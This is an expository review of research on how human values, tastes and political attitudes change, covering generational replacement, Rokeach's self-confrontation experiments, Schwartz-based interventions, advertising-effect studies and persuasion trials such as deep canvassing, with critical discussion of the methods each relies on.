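### How a society changes when its members do not

In 1972, more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. A shift like this can happen without anyone changing their mind, if older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Suppose a sixth of all adults are replaced every ten years, and 30 per cent of those who die support some policy, compared with 70 per cent of the newcomers. National support will then rise by almost seven percentage points a decade, even if every individual keeps the same opinion.

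Hedonism in the Netherlands fits this pattern. Leijen and colleagues found that Millennials valued it most and the oldest generation least, but that no generation's rating changed over the 12 years. A single survey would have seemed to support Schwartz's proposal that people care less about pleasure as they age. If later generations resemble the Millennials, the country will come to value pleasure more as the oldest generation dies.

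American opinion on marijuana and on gay marriage changed greatly over the same years, but in different ways. Kiley and Vaisey found that individuals gave consistent answers about legalising marijuana, with little lasting change, so most of the shift came from younger generations replacing older ones. Many adults changed their minds about gay rights, and all six questions on the subject showed lasting change. During this period, Obama and other leading Democrats came out in favour of gay marriage, and some leading Republicans began to support it. Kiley and Vaisey take this as a sign that adults revise their views when an issue is prominent and political leaders change position. They add that few issues can be this prominent at the same time.

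Their data cannot separate the influence of leaders from that of other causes, such as getting to know gay people. The answers also don't show whether people's terminal values changed or only their beliefs about what equality requires.

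## Experiments that try to change values directly

Adults' values change little from year to year, yet some psychologists have reported changing them in a single session. The best-known method is self-confrontation, which Milton Rokeach developed with students at Michigan State University in the late 1960s. The experimenter gives people an unflattering interpretation of their own priorities and lets them decide how to respond.

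### Rokeach's self-confrontation method

*Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974) describes the procedure. Each student ranked Rokeach's 18 terminal values and then guessed how other students at the university had ranked them. The experimenter then showed the students the actual averages, in which freedom came first and equality eleventh, and suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about anyone else's.

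The students then said whether they sympathised with the civil-rights movement, and saw a table that grouped earlier students by their answers to the same question. *The Functional Relationship Between Values, Attitudes, and Black Militancy* (Weddell, 1971) reports that those who had taken part in demonstrations ranked freedom sixth and equality fifth, while unsympathetic students ranked freedom first and equality 17th. The experimenter suggested that opponents of civil rights might want freedom only for themselves. Finally, the students compared their own rankings with the table and marked whether they were satisfied with where they had put each value. A control group ranked the values and heard no interpretation.

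Rokeach measured values again after three weeks, three to five months, and 15 to 17 months. By the last survey, equality had risen 2.68 places among the treated students and 0.32 in the control group, while freedom had risen 1.59 and 0.22 places respectively. More of the treated students than the control group also responded to appeals to join the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil-rights organisation. McLellan reports that Rokeach's team recorded such behaviour for up to 21 months. Hollen, who helped with the research, adds that a different experimenter measured racial attitudes on separate occasions, so the students had less reason to connect those questions with the original session.

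The results are weaker evidence of spread, because the procedure brought up civil rights. In an earlier study, Rokeach gave one group a shorter version without the table on civil rights. Equality still rose in their rankings, though somewhat less, but according to McLellan this group's attitudes towards Black people and equal rights had changed less after three months than the control group's. If the students had come to care more about equality in general, these attitudes would probably have changed somewhat even without a prompt. Besides raising equality in students' rankings, the full procedure may have taught them to connect it with civil rights.

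### Why the procedure works

Rokeach thought people change a value because its conflict with their self-image makes them dissatisfied. Weddell reports that students who had marked themselves as dissatisfied with their value rankings changed them more than satisfied students did.

McLellan tested which parts of the procedure produce the effect. He surveyed 300 students, assigned them at random to five groups three weeks later, and surveyed them again after another four weeks. The table gives each group's average ranking in the last survey, adjusted for its earlier answers, where 1 is the most important.

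| What the students received | Equality | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 7.55 | 4.87 |
| Peers' rankings and interpretation, without ranking their own values | 8.60 | 4.33 |
| Own and peers' rankings, no interpretation | 9.17 | 5.52 |
| Own rankings and interpretation, no peers' rankings | 9.14 | 5.95 |
| Control | 9.42 | 5.75 |

Participants who went through the full procedure ranked equality 1.87 places higher than the control group did, a difference of about 0.6 of the spread in rankings that remained after the adjustment. An ordinary Cohen's d would be smaller because the unadjusted spread is wider. Leaving out either the peers' rankings or the experimenter's interpretation removed nearly all of the effect.

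McLellan concluded that suggestion alone can hardly create even the appearance of a changed value. The students who saw no peer rankings heard the experimenter connect a low ranking of equality with indifference to others, so they could guess which answer he preferred. Yet four weeks later they ranked equality about where the control group did. McLellan also cited an experiment by Rokeach and Cochrane in which the procedure changed values as much when participants were anonymous in a classroom as when they met the experimenter face to face. If they had changed their answers to please him, they should have changed them more face to face.

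The rise in freedom is harder to explain, since nobody had argued for it. Freedom came second in McLellan's table of peers' averages, although the students themselves had placed it between sixth and seventh on average. This is possible because a value can have the second-best average without many people ranking it second. Some students may have raised freedom towards what looked like the norm, but the control group saw the same averages and hardly moved. The norm cannot explain the rise in equality, which came only tenth in the table.

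A graduate student in the same department kept the form of Rokeach's argument but changed its content. One version contrasted equality with happiness instead of freedom, and still connected both to civil rights. Equality rose 2.29 places over six weeks, compared with 0.48 in the control group. Another version was about labour unions, and equality rose no more than in the control group. An accusation of selfishness may work only when it concerns an injustice that people already recognise. Support for civil rights did not change with either version, but six weeks may have been too short, since in Rokeach's main study it rose only after three to five months.

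The method's reliance on self-image limits what it could achieve. McLellan argues that an experimenter can reveal a person's self-image but not create it, and he expected no change in students who did not think of themselves as fair-minded. On this account, the students already wanted to be people who cared about others' freedom, and they ranked equality higher to match. The same technique could not have made them less egalitarian.

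It is also unclear how much the students' first rankings meant to them. Rokeach acknowledged that many people found the task so hard that they felt their rankings were more or less random. A student who learns that ranking "equality" low looks selfish may correct a careless answer without caring any more about other people. A corrected answer alone wouldn't explain why a student joined the NAACP months later, but the experiment may have made a concern the student already had harder to ignore.

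### Two attempts with other values

Hollen tried more conventional persuasion. He gave 176 students a message of about 225 words on why Americans should care more about "a world of beauty", one of Rokeach's 18 values. The message came from a speech in which Rokeach expressed disappointment that people ranked this value so low. The students then rated their agreement with five statements about damage to the environment. Beauty's average rank rose by 3.34 places, from 11.77 to 8.43, compared with 0.09 in a control group of 143. A month later, Hollen retested 39 of the treated students, who ranked beauty 3.87 places higher than they had originally.

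The expected answer was unusually obvious in this experiment, because the questionnaire introduced Rokeach as the author of the scale the students were about to fill in again, and they had just learned that he was disappointed by low rankings of beauty. The result a month later rules out a passing thought about nature as the explanation, but the students were answering the same questions for the same researchers and could have remembered what Rokeach wanted.

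Hollen also asked about seven proposals related to beauty. Three gained more support than in the control group: beautifying highways, banning cars from cities and prohibiting non-returnable bottles. Support for four unrelated proposals, such as legalising marijuana, did not change significantly. A changed value should produce this pattern, but a changed belief could too. The five statements described the damage to nature as serious, harmful to health and likely to get worse, and anyone who came to believe this would have a new reason to support the same proposals. Hollen asked what each proposal would do for beauty before the message but not after it, so he could not check whether those beliefs had changed.

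Weddell adapted Rokeach's procedure to try to make Black students at Southern University in Louisiana more militant. He wrote a new list of values and told the students that people who worked to help the Black community ranked "black value system" second and "a world at peace" 16th, while others ranked "a world at peace" first and "black value system" 15th. Each student took only one follow-up test, either immediately, after three weeks or after six weeks. The table gives the average rankings, with 1 as the most important.

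| Time of test | World at peace: treated | World at peace: control | Black value system: treated | Black value system: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 9.5 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| After three weeks | 6.5 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 14.2 |
| After six weeks | 8.1 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 12.2 |

Both values moved as intended straight after the session. At three weeks, only "black value system" still differed clearly between the groups, and at six weeks neither value did. Four scales measuring militant attitudes showed no difference between the groups at any point. The exact course of the decline is uncertain because the groups had only 21 to 29 students each, and the control students' rankings of "black value system" varied by more than three places between tests.

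Weddell suggested that his design showed the technique's true strength, because Rokeach's students could take all three later tests and might have remembered the purpose of the study or their previous answers. McLellan's explanation was that Weddell had asked students to give up peace, a value they prized, while Rokeach had only asked his to take equality as seriously as freedom. Both explanations could be right, but Weddell's objection applies less to the NAACP result, which did not depend on remembering a ranking.

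### Experiments based on Schwartz's theory

Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments, published between 1998 and 2019, that used Schwartz's theory of values. Most found significant changes, and the reported effect sizes were usually small to medium. University students took part in 22 of the 25. The exceptions were a study of German schoolchildren, an online study of Canadian adults, and a study of four volunteers who spent 180 days in a sealed habitat. The review's table lists only one of the 25 as measuring behaviour, and it was not one of the two with a long follow-up. Russo and colleagues warn that unsuccessful experiments may have gone unpublished.

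The experiments also covered a narrow range of values. Fourteen tried to change only self-transcendence values, meaning concern for others and for nature, which most people already admire. None of these 14 tested whether people can be persuaded to care less about others, which may be much harder.

Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues carried out a more balanced test in 2009. They assigned 175 British students to a control group or to one of four groups, one for each region of Schwartz's circle. Students in these four groups ranked their values, then saw an invented ranking, presented as their peers' average, that put the values in their group's region first. They compared it with their own ranking, read a short essay about the importance of those values and the people who hold them, and wrote about why their peers might rate them so highly. The promoted values rose in importance and the opposing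 ones fell.

The fall in the opposing values is some evidence that the students were not just trying to please the experimenters. A student who was would know which values to raise, but would have less reason to lower the ones that Schwartz's theory places opposite them. However, merely thinking about a value could produce the same pattern, because someone thinking about achievement may find kindness less pressing for the moment. The researchers did not measure values again after the experiment, so they could not tell how long the change lasted.

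Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) combined several techniques in a 30-minute programme to make Israeli students more concerned about others. The students read scientific evidence that helping others is beneficial and that people are kinder than most of us think. They ticked off common helpful acts they had done and wrote about a time when they had helped someone. Finally, each wrote an essay to convince a panel of reviewers that benevolence matters. The control group did similar exercises about personality.

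The programme raised the importance of self-transcendence values by 0.53 in Cohen's d. In a separate experiment with 46 students, it raised the likelihood of helpful behaviour by 0.64. In another, with 58 students, values were still 0.43 higher after four weeks. The 0.53 and 0.43 come from different students, so the difference between them does not measure how fast the effect faded. Both figures are also imprecise. A simple comparison of two groups of 29 would have a margin of error of about ±0.5, although measuring the students beforehand narrows it.

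Still, this is the strongest evidence in the review that a deliberate intervention can change values for weeks. In their first experiment, the researchers used different questionnaires before and after the programme, which reduced the influence of remembered answers. They did less to hide what they hoped to find, since every student had just spent part of the session arguing for benevolence. The students also supplied many of the reasons themselves, so the result is better evidence about guided self-persuasion than about how a speaker affects a listener.

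Stories may also change values. In a study by Döring and Hillbrink (2015), 82 schoolchildren aged 13 to 15 watched scenes from *Into the Wild*, a film about a young man who abandons conventional life for the wilderness, while 72 others did a puzzle. Universalism rose among the viewers by 0.40 and conservation fell by 0.53. The film did not argue for anything as an essay does, so the children were less likely to be trying to give the right answer. But the follow-up was as short as in most of the other experiments.

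The review's other long follow-up was less encouraging. Hirose (2004) asked 70 female students in Japan to imagine how they would feel if they achieved each of their values. The students rated the values as more important straight afterwards, but three months later they still rated only three higher than before: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suggest that Japanese politics at the time may have kept the last two prominent. With so many values tested, a few could also have stayed higher by chance.

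The largest effects in the review came from the sealed-habitat study, in which universalism and benevolence each changed by about two standard deviations. Russo and colleagues take this as a sign that adapting to new circumstances is the most effective way to change values. But the habitat study had only four participants and no control group, and it involved confinement rather than a persuasive message.

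### Attacks on equality

Under the truism hypothesis, people have few arguments for values that everyone around them shares, so a hostile message should damage those values. Maio and Olson tested a milder form of this idea in 1998. They asked students to list reasons why self-transcendence values were or were not important to them, while a control group gave reasons for liking or disliking drinks. According to Russo and colleagues, the students who examined their values then rated them as more important. This result is consistent with the hypothesis, which predicts that unexamined values are unstable but not which way they will move. However, it means that making people think about a value is an unreliable way to weaken it.

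In the experiments by Bernard, Maio and Olson, students prepared a defence of equality before reading an essay that attacked it. Some wrote arguments in its favour, and others rebutted arguments against it. After the attack, both groups rated equality higher than students who had prepared no defence, with a difference of 0.57. In a follow-up experiment, reading a list of reasons also helped. The 0.57 measures the benefit of the defence, so it doesn't show how far the attack lowered ratings. Some of that benefit may not be resistance to the attack, since writing in praise of equality could raise its rating even if no attack followed.

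Blankenship, Wegener and Murray (2012) measured the effect of an attack more directly. In one experiment, students who read a message against equality rated equality less favourably and with less confidence than students who read an irrelevant message. In another, an attack on equality lowered both ratings more than an attack on affirmative action did. So a brief message can weaken support for a value that most students share, as the truism hypothesis predicts.

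These results do not establish how much values resist persuasion compared with attitudes. To find out, researchers would need to attack a value and a policy with equally strong arguments and compare how much support for each one drops. Blankenship and colleagues also asked how favourable students felt towards equality rather than how much weight they gave it against other values, and they asked straight after the message.

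Confidence in a value can also fall without the value itself changing. In another experiment, the same researchers asked students to recall a time when they had felt either sure or doubtful about the value of freedom. Those who recalled doubt became less confident in the value but liked it just as much. People who are unsure of a value might rely on it less when judging a policy, so a persuader could weaken the value's influence without changing how much people care about it.

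### Changed values, passing thoughts and expected answers

Ye and Ng (2019) showed 179 students in China ten pictures associated with either Western or Chinese culture. The Western pictures raised questionnaire scores for values focused on the self by 0.40, and the Chinese pictures raised scores for values focused on others and on social order by 0.43. These changes are as large as the one that Arieli, Grant and Sagiv found after four weeks. The pictures probably brought some values to mind rather than altering what the students cared about for its own sake. A change of this size immediately after a message is therefore poor evidence that the value itself has changed.

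Measuring behaviour straight away has the same weakness. Russo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sagiv, Sverdlik and Schwarz made students more likely to cooperate in a game by bringing self-transcendence values to mind. Researchers usually do not measure whether a value has become more important in such priming experiments because, in their theory, a reminder can lead people to act on a value they already hold.

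The time and setting of a measurement can help separate the possible explanations. The table shows whether each explanation predicts a difference between treated and control participants.

| Explanation | Immediately afterwards | Weeks later, in the same study | Weeks later, in an apparently unrelated setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message brought a value to mind | Yes | No, unless something recalls it | No |
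| Participants gave the expected answer | Yes | Possibly | No |
| The value became more important | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Studies by Hollen, by McLellan, and by Arieli, Grant and Sagiv each found differences weeks later, but measured them in sessions of that same study. McLellan tried to hide his purpose by telling students that he had revised the questionnaires in response to their comments. Rokeach's NAACP appeals come closest to the last column, since an increase in membership is hard to explain as an attempt to please a researcher.

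Even a change in values that lasts and shows up in an unrelated setting could rest on a belief. Researchers can check this by retracting the message's claims and measuring values again. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues could have done so easily, because they had invented the peer rankings and explained the study's purpose to participants at the end.

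## Advertising trials and consumer tastes

Most of the experiments on values recorded only what students wrote on a questionnaire. Advertising researchers can study purchases instead, and shops have new sales figures every week, much more often than elections produce results. American advertisers spent $256 billion in 2019, including $66 billion on television (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021, *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*). Tastes in brands ought to be fairly easy to change, since few people have much at stake in which brand of yogurt they eat.

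### Television advertising for 288 brands

Shapiro and colleagues studied 288 established brands of packaged goods in the United States from 2010 to 2014. They matched weekly sales in 12,671 stores with estimates of how many households in each local television market saw each commercial. Firms advertise more where and when they expect to sell more, so the researchers adjusted for each store's usual sales, the season and national trends. The remaining differences in advertising are close to accidental, because advertisers buy most television time in bulk, long in advance, and often have to take whatever slots are left.

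A commercial can affect sales for weeks after it runs. To allow for this, the researchers gave each brand a stock of advertising that shrinks by a tenth each week:

A_t = a_t + 0.9 × a_(t−1) + 0.9² × a_(t−2) + …

log(sales) = β × log(1 + A_t) + other factors

where a_t is the advertising that households saw in week t, A_t is the stock, and β is approximately the long-run elasticity. At this rate, half of a commercial's influence is gone in about six and a half weeks. The rate is an assumption, but the elasticities were similarly small when the researchers estimated it from the data.

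The median elasticity was 0.014 and the mean 0.023. Two-thirds of the estimates were not significantly different from zero, 26 per cent were significantly positive, and 7 per cent were significantly negative.

At the median elasticity of 0.014, a brand that permanently doubles its advertising raises its sales by 1.0 per cent. At the typical brand's price elasticity, a price cut of about 0.6 per cent would raise sales by as much. A brand with the sample's median revenue ($341 million a year) and median television budget ($10.5 million) would spend another $10.5 million to gain about $3.3 million in sales, or $1 million in profit at a 30 per cent margin.

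Earlier researchers had reported much larger effects. Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch (2011), in *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity*, found an average short-term elasticity of 0.12 across 872 estimates from 57 studies. Part of the gap arises because earlier researchers did not adjust enough for where and when firms advertise. Without its adjustments for store, season and trend, the 288-brand study would have produced a median of 0.030, about twice its adjusted figure.

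Selective publication also inflated the earlier averages. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, noticed that the least precise studies tended to report the largest elasticities, as they would if researchers and journals favoured significant results. They fitted the equation

reported elasticity = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

in which b₀ is what a perfectly precise study should find. Their estimate of b₁ was about 1.9. It would be about 2.3 if advertising did nothing and researchers reported only significant positive results. The correction reduced the average short-term elasticity from 0.09 to 0.0008 and the long-term one from 0.14 to 0.03. Neither corrected figure differs significantly from zero, and the long-term one comes from only 42 estimates.

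| Evidence | Elasticity | Rise in sales if advertising doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies, long-term average | 0.24 | 18.1% |
| Earlier studies, short-term average | 0.12 | 8.7% |
| Randomised cable-television trials, 1980s | 0.05 | 3.5% |
| Long-term average, corrected for publication bias | 0.03 | 2.1% |
| 288 brands, mean | 0.023 | 1.6% |
| 288 brands, median | 0.014 | 1.0% |

The 288-brand study also tested whether advertising spreads to products that a commercial does not mention, such as whether a Coke Zero commercial makes people like Diet Coke more. The median effect of a related product's advertising was almost exactly zero, and significant gains were no more common than significant losses. This is only weak evidence against spread, because a commercial could make people like all the related drinks more while also drawing buyers from the others to the advertised one.

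These elasticities apply to established brands that advertise somewhat more or less than usual. They do not measure how much past advertising contributes to a brand's current sales. If decades of commercials have made people in one region love a soft drink, the model treats the high sales there as a permanent feature of the stores.

### Why trials miss small effects and other methods exaggerate them

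A firm may learn little about its advertising even from a randomised trial. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 such trials of online advertising by large American retailers and financial firms. A typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person, and people spent an average of $7 with the retailer while it ran. To earn a 25 per cent return, the campaign had to raise that average by 35 cents, or 5 per cent. But most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot, so the standard deviation of spending was $75. A campaign that achieved the 25 per cent return would therefore have a Cohen's d of 0.35 / 75, or 0.0047, less than a fortieth of what psychologists call a small effect.

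How clearly such an effect stands out from chance depends on the number of people in each group, n:

t = √(n/2) × d

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of about 2. With a million people in each group, the expected t is 3.3, and the trial will probably detect the effect. With 100,000 in each group, it is 1.04, and Lewis and Rao calculate that the trial would miss the effect about three times in four. Telling a good return from a poor one takes far more data. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the published version of their paper, reports that the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide.

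A null result from a trial with 100,000 people in each group is therefore weak evidence that a campaign had no effect. Such a trial would almost certainly detect a d of 0.05, however, so the result is strong evidence against a large effect.

Comparing people who happened to see an advertisement with people who did not is much less reliable. Lewis and Rao imagine an advertisement that costs half a cent per viewer and earns $30 on each extra sale, so it breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If its viewers were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than other people, the comparison would show a difference 600 times as large as the advertisement's real effect. Even a one-point gap would make the difference 60 times as large.

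Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, found a similar problem with search advertising at the online marketplace eBay. Their large field experiments showed that the true returns were a fraction of what non-experimental methods had suggested. Someone who types "eBay" into a search engine already means to visit the site. If she clicks on a paid link, an analyst who counts clicks will credit the advertisement with her purchase, although she would otherwise have clicked on the free link below it. Advertisements on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. On other searches, they increased purchases by new and infrequent customers but not by regular ones.

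### Informing, reminding and changing what people like

An advertisement can inform people about a product, remind them of it, or make them like it more. The eBay results best fit the idea that advertisements inform. A newcomer may learn from an advertisement that the site sells what she is looking for, whereas a regular customer already knows. Korkames and colleagues found higher elasticities for products whose markets are still growing, which also fits because fewer people know about such products.

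Reminders are harder to distinguish from a change in liking, because either can raise sales. Researchers can tell them apart only if they also know how long the effect lasted and what buyers thought of the product. To isolate liking, researchers would have to ask people about a familiar product that is in front of them, so that neither new information nor a reminder could make much difference.

Psychologists study liking more directly with evaluative conditioning. They repeatedly show people an object next to something pleasant or unpleasant, then measure whether people like the object more or less. Many commercials use the same kind of pairing, such as one that shows friends on a beach with a soft drink and gives almost no information about the drink.

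*Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025), a meta-analysis of attempts to change existing likings and behaviour with such conditioning, combines 505 effect sizes from 23,845 participants. The average effect was small (Hedges' g = 0.21), and the paper describes it as "minimally efficient". Effects were larger immediately afterwards than after a delay. The results showed signs of publication bias, but the studies varied too much for a firm conclusion.

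The average effect is the same size as the shift experimenters can produce just by hinting at the answer they expect. Such hints probably do not explain the whole effect, because it was larger on implicit measures than on stated opinions. Implicit measures typically infer liking from how fast people respond, which makes them harder to fake. But a fast response may mean only that a pleasant association comes easily to mind, and the weaker results after a delay are consistent with this being part of the effect. The evidence suggests that advertisers can change tastes a little, and that much of the change fades unless they repeat the message.

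### Materialism and life satisfaction

Critics suspect that advertising, besides selling particular products, teaches people to care more about money and possessions. Opree, Buijzen and colleagues (2014) looked for this effect in *Children's advertising exposure, advertised product desire, and materialism*, surveying 466 Dutch children aged 8 to 11 in October 2006 and again a year later. Children who saw more television advertising at the start were more materialistic a year later. According to Dunkeld, Wright and colleagues, a greater desire for the advertised products fully accounted for this link.

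If that analysis is right, the children first came to want particular products and then came to regard possessions in general more highly, so a change in taste spread to something closer to a value. But part of what researchers call materialism is a belief. Children and Media Australia's *Children's values are being shaped by TV ads* describes the children as coming to equate consumer goods with happiness and success. A girl who thinks toys will make her happy may value possessions only as a means to happiness.

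The repeated survey helps establish that the exposure came before the change, but it does not rule out a common cause. For example, parents who let their children watch a lot of commercial television may also talk more about money, and their children might have grown more materialistic without the commercials. Two surveys also cannot confirm a three-step sequence, because researchers would need a measurement in between to see whether desire for products rose before materialism did.

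The effect may also depend on the child. *Media attention Opree, Buijzen, Valkenburg* (2012), from the Amsterdam research centre CCAM, reports a related analysis in which unhappy children became more materialistic over one year, but only if they often saw television advertising. Materialistic children did not become less happy.

*Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction* (Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues, 2019) matched advertising spending in 27 European countries with surveys of about 900,000 people between 1980 and 2011. When a country's advertising rose, its citizens' satisfaction with life tended to fall over the next few years, even after adjustment for income, unemployment and permanent differences between countries.

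Satisfaction was measured on a scale from 1 to 4, and the coefficient on the logarithm of the previous three years' spending was −0.097. Doubling that spending would therefore be associated with a fall of 0.097 × ln 2, or about 0.07 points. Michel and colleagues give 0.09 because they use an approximation that holds only for small changes. Even 0.07 is substantial, since being married was associated with a rise of 0.17.

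Low satisfaction did not predict later advertising, which counts against the idea that unhappiness leads firms to advertise more. But advertising may have grown alongside other causes of dissatisfaction, such as household debt, and adjusting for permanent differences between countries does not correct for this. Only newspaper and magazine advertising had a clear negative link with satisfaction, which is odd, because if advertisements make people unhappy by stirring up desires, television should do so at least as effectively. Michel and colleagues accept that their results do not allow a strict causal interpretation.

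Even proof that advertising affects satisfaction would not show that it changes values. A person may become less satisfied because advertisements keep showing them things they cannot afford, even though they care no more about possessions than before.

### Whether small effects add up over a lifetime

Those who think advertising shapes values can reply that a lifetime of advertisements may have a large effect even if a single one has almost none. Lewis and Rao cite an estimate that a typical American sees 25 to 45 minutes of television commercials a day. Even the lower figure comes to about 150 hours a year.

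How much small effects accumulate depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose one week of advertising makes people care more about possessions by 0.005 standard deviations. If none of this fades, the total reaches 0.2 after 40 weeks and 2.6 after ten years. If a tenth of the accumulated effect fades each week, as Shapiro and colleagues assumed for sales, the total never exceeds 0.05. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for values, but effects on values might fade more slowly than effects on sales.

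Trials of single brands cannot show whether advertising as a whole changes people's values. Rival brands compete for the same customers, so their advertisements partly cancel out, but nearly all of them encourage people to buy things. The control group in a single-brand trial still sees every other brand's commercials, so both groups receive almost the same encouragement to consume, and comparing them cannot detect its effect. The stability of adults' values in long-term surveys does not answer the question either, since advertising might have had most of its influence in childhood.

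A better test would keep a random group of people away from advertising for years. Facebook has done something close to this since 2013, by keeping advertisements out of the newsfeeds of a random 0.5 per cent of its users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) offered 53,083 users, some from this group and some who saw advertisements as usual, money to deactivate their accounts for a month. The median user wanted $31.95 in the group without advertisements and $31.04 in the group with them. The study would probably have detected a true difference of more than $3.18. Five of the seven authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research.

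The offers measured how much people valued Facebook, which is weak evidence of whether advertising had changed what they cared about in life. But researchers could give both groups a questionnaire on materialism. Because the recommendation system chose posts for both groups, any difference would be due to the advertisements. That difference would still understate the influence of advertising as a whole, since people with no advertisements in their newsfeeds see them almost everywhere else.

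## Persuasion experiments on political and moral questions

Political campaigners try to change what voters think is true, which policies they favour and sometimes what they care about. Researchers can therefore use campaign messages to compare effects on beliefs, attitudes and values in the same people. Most measure only beliefs and attitudes, but a few experiments come close to testing values.

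### Corrected beliefs and unchanged attitudes

Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tried to correct this mistake in seven survey experiments over 11 years. They typically told people that about 12% of residents were born abroad. In one experiment, according to the political science website Good Authority, people's estimates fell by six percentage points after they read the figure, and by 11 points if the researchers explicitly corrected their guess.

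Attitudes to immigration hardly moved. In the first four experiments, described in a 2016 version of the paper, people rated whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, from 1 (many more) to 5 (many fewer). In 2006, people whose guess the researchers corrected scored 0.24 points higher than people who only guessed. In 2008, people who read the true figure scored 0.29 points lower. In the two 2010 experiments combined, the difference was 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The correction didn't have more effect on people who had overestimated the most.

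A new belief should change an attitude only if it is about something the person values, and most people may not care how many immigrants there are. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that exaggerated estimates of this number may result from hostility to immigrants instead of causing it. Their experiments are good evidence that attitudes toward immigration don't depend on beliefs about the number of immigrants, but they don't show that attitudes generally resist facts. In an experiment by Haaland and Roth (2020), telling people about research on how immigration affects the job market did increase support for immigration, perhaps because many people care about jobs.

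A person could also accept a corrected fact but keep her attitude by changing the standard she judges by. *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes* (Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave, 2026) tested for this in an experiment on food stamps, a form of American welfare. Some participants were told that 15 per cent of first-generation Mexican immigrants received food stamps. People who had guessed too high lowered their estimates, but they did not become more favourable to immigration or to spending on food stamps.

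Rovelo and colleagues also asked what share of Mexican immigrants should be allowed to receive food stamps. Among the people who had overestimated the most, the average answer was about 43 per cent without the correction and 34 per cent with it. They interpret this as people raising their standards for immigrants' behaviour so that they could go on disapproving of them. They call the evidence suggestive, because they had not planned to analyse this group separately and the difference among all overestimators could be chance.

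The lower figure could also reflect a change in beliefs about poverty. Someone who thinks every poor family should get food stamps, and learns that fewer immigrants receive them than she supposed, may conclude that fewer immigrants are poor. Her answer would then fall even though her standard had not changed. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by asking how poor a family should have to be to qualify.

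### Political advertisements and campaign contact

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign on 34,000 people. Each week, they showed some participants campaign advertisements and others a car-insurance commercial, then asked about the candidates. Across 59 experiments, an advertisement moved ratings of its target by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. This is a Cohen's d of about 0.03 to 0.05, depending on how widely the ratings varied. Voting intentions moved by 0.7 percentage points, which was not significantly different from zero.

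Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect hid large effects on particular groups. Attacks and positive messages worked about equally well, as did messages to Democrats, Republicans and independents. The results varied no more from one experiment to the next than chance would produce. The experiments measured immediate effects, so they don't show how much of the influence lasted until election day.

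*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines earlier trials of letters, phone calls, home visits and advertisements in actual campaigns. The table gives the average change in the vote, in percentage points, among people the campaigns reached.

| Election and timing | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
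| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary election | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Vote on a ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

If half of the voters would have supported the campaign's side anyway, the persuasion rate is about 6 per cent for ballot measures and 0.3 per cent for late contact in a general election. Kalla and Broockman added nine trials of door-to-door canvassing, which also had an average effect of zero. Rival campaigns cannot have cancelled out the effects by responding, because they did not know which voters had been treated.

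The effect of persuasion faded quickly in two of the earlier trials. In one, television advertisements raised a candidate's support by 5.4 points at first, but the effect later fell to −0.2 points. In the other, the effect of letters fell from 3.0 points to −0.7.

Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference between elections to party labels. In a general election, most voters already know from the label which candidate suits them, and by the last weeks they have heard the main arguments. Ballot measures have no party label, so a new argument can influence voters more. On this account, voters are hard to persuade when a choice is already tied to a lasting loyalty. That loyalty may come from terminal values, but it could equally come from habit or from the people they spend time with.

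### Deep canvassing

In deep canvassing, a visitor listens without judging and exchanges personal stories with a voter instead of mainly arguing. Kalla and Broockman (2019) tested which part of these conversations matters in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. Canvassers reached 2,374 voters at their doors in Tennessee and California. With one group, they made arguments about unauthorised immigrants, asked voters to recall a time when someone had shown them compassion, and told stories about immigrants they knew. A second group heard the same arguments without the stories, and a third briefly discussed an unrelated subject with the canvassers.

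Arguments alone had an effect of 0.02 (Cohen's d), no different from chance. The full conversation had a lasting effect.

| | After 1 week | After 1 month | After 3–6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for policies that help unauthorised immigrants | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Reduction in prejudice | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

These figures include people who opened the door but would not talk. Among those who started the conversation, the average effect on all the questions together was 0.12 instead of 0.08. This is well below the 0.43 that Arieli, Grant and Sagiv found after four weeks, but the evidence is stronger because the voters had little reason to give the answers the canvassers wanted. They answered what looked like a general opinion survey, and none of their comments suggested that they connected it with the visit.

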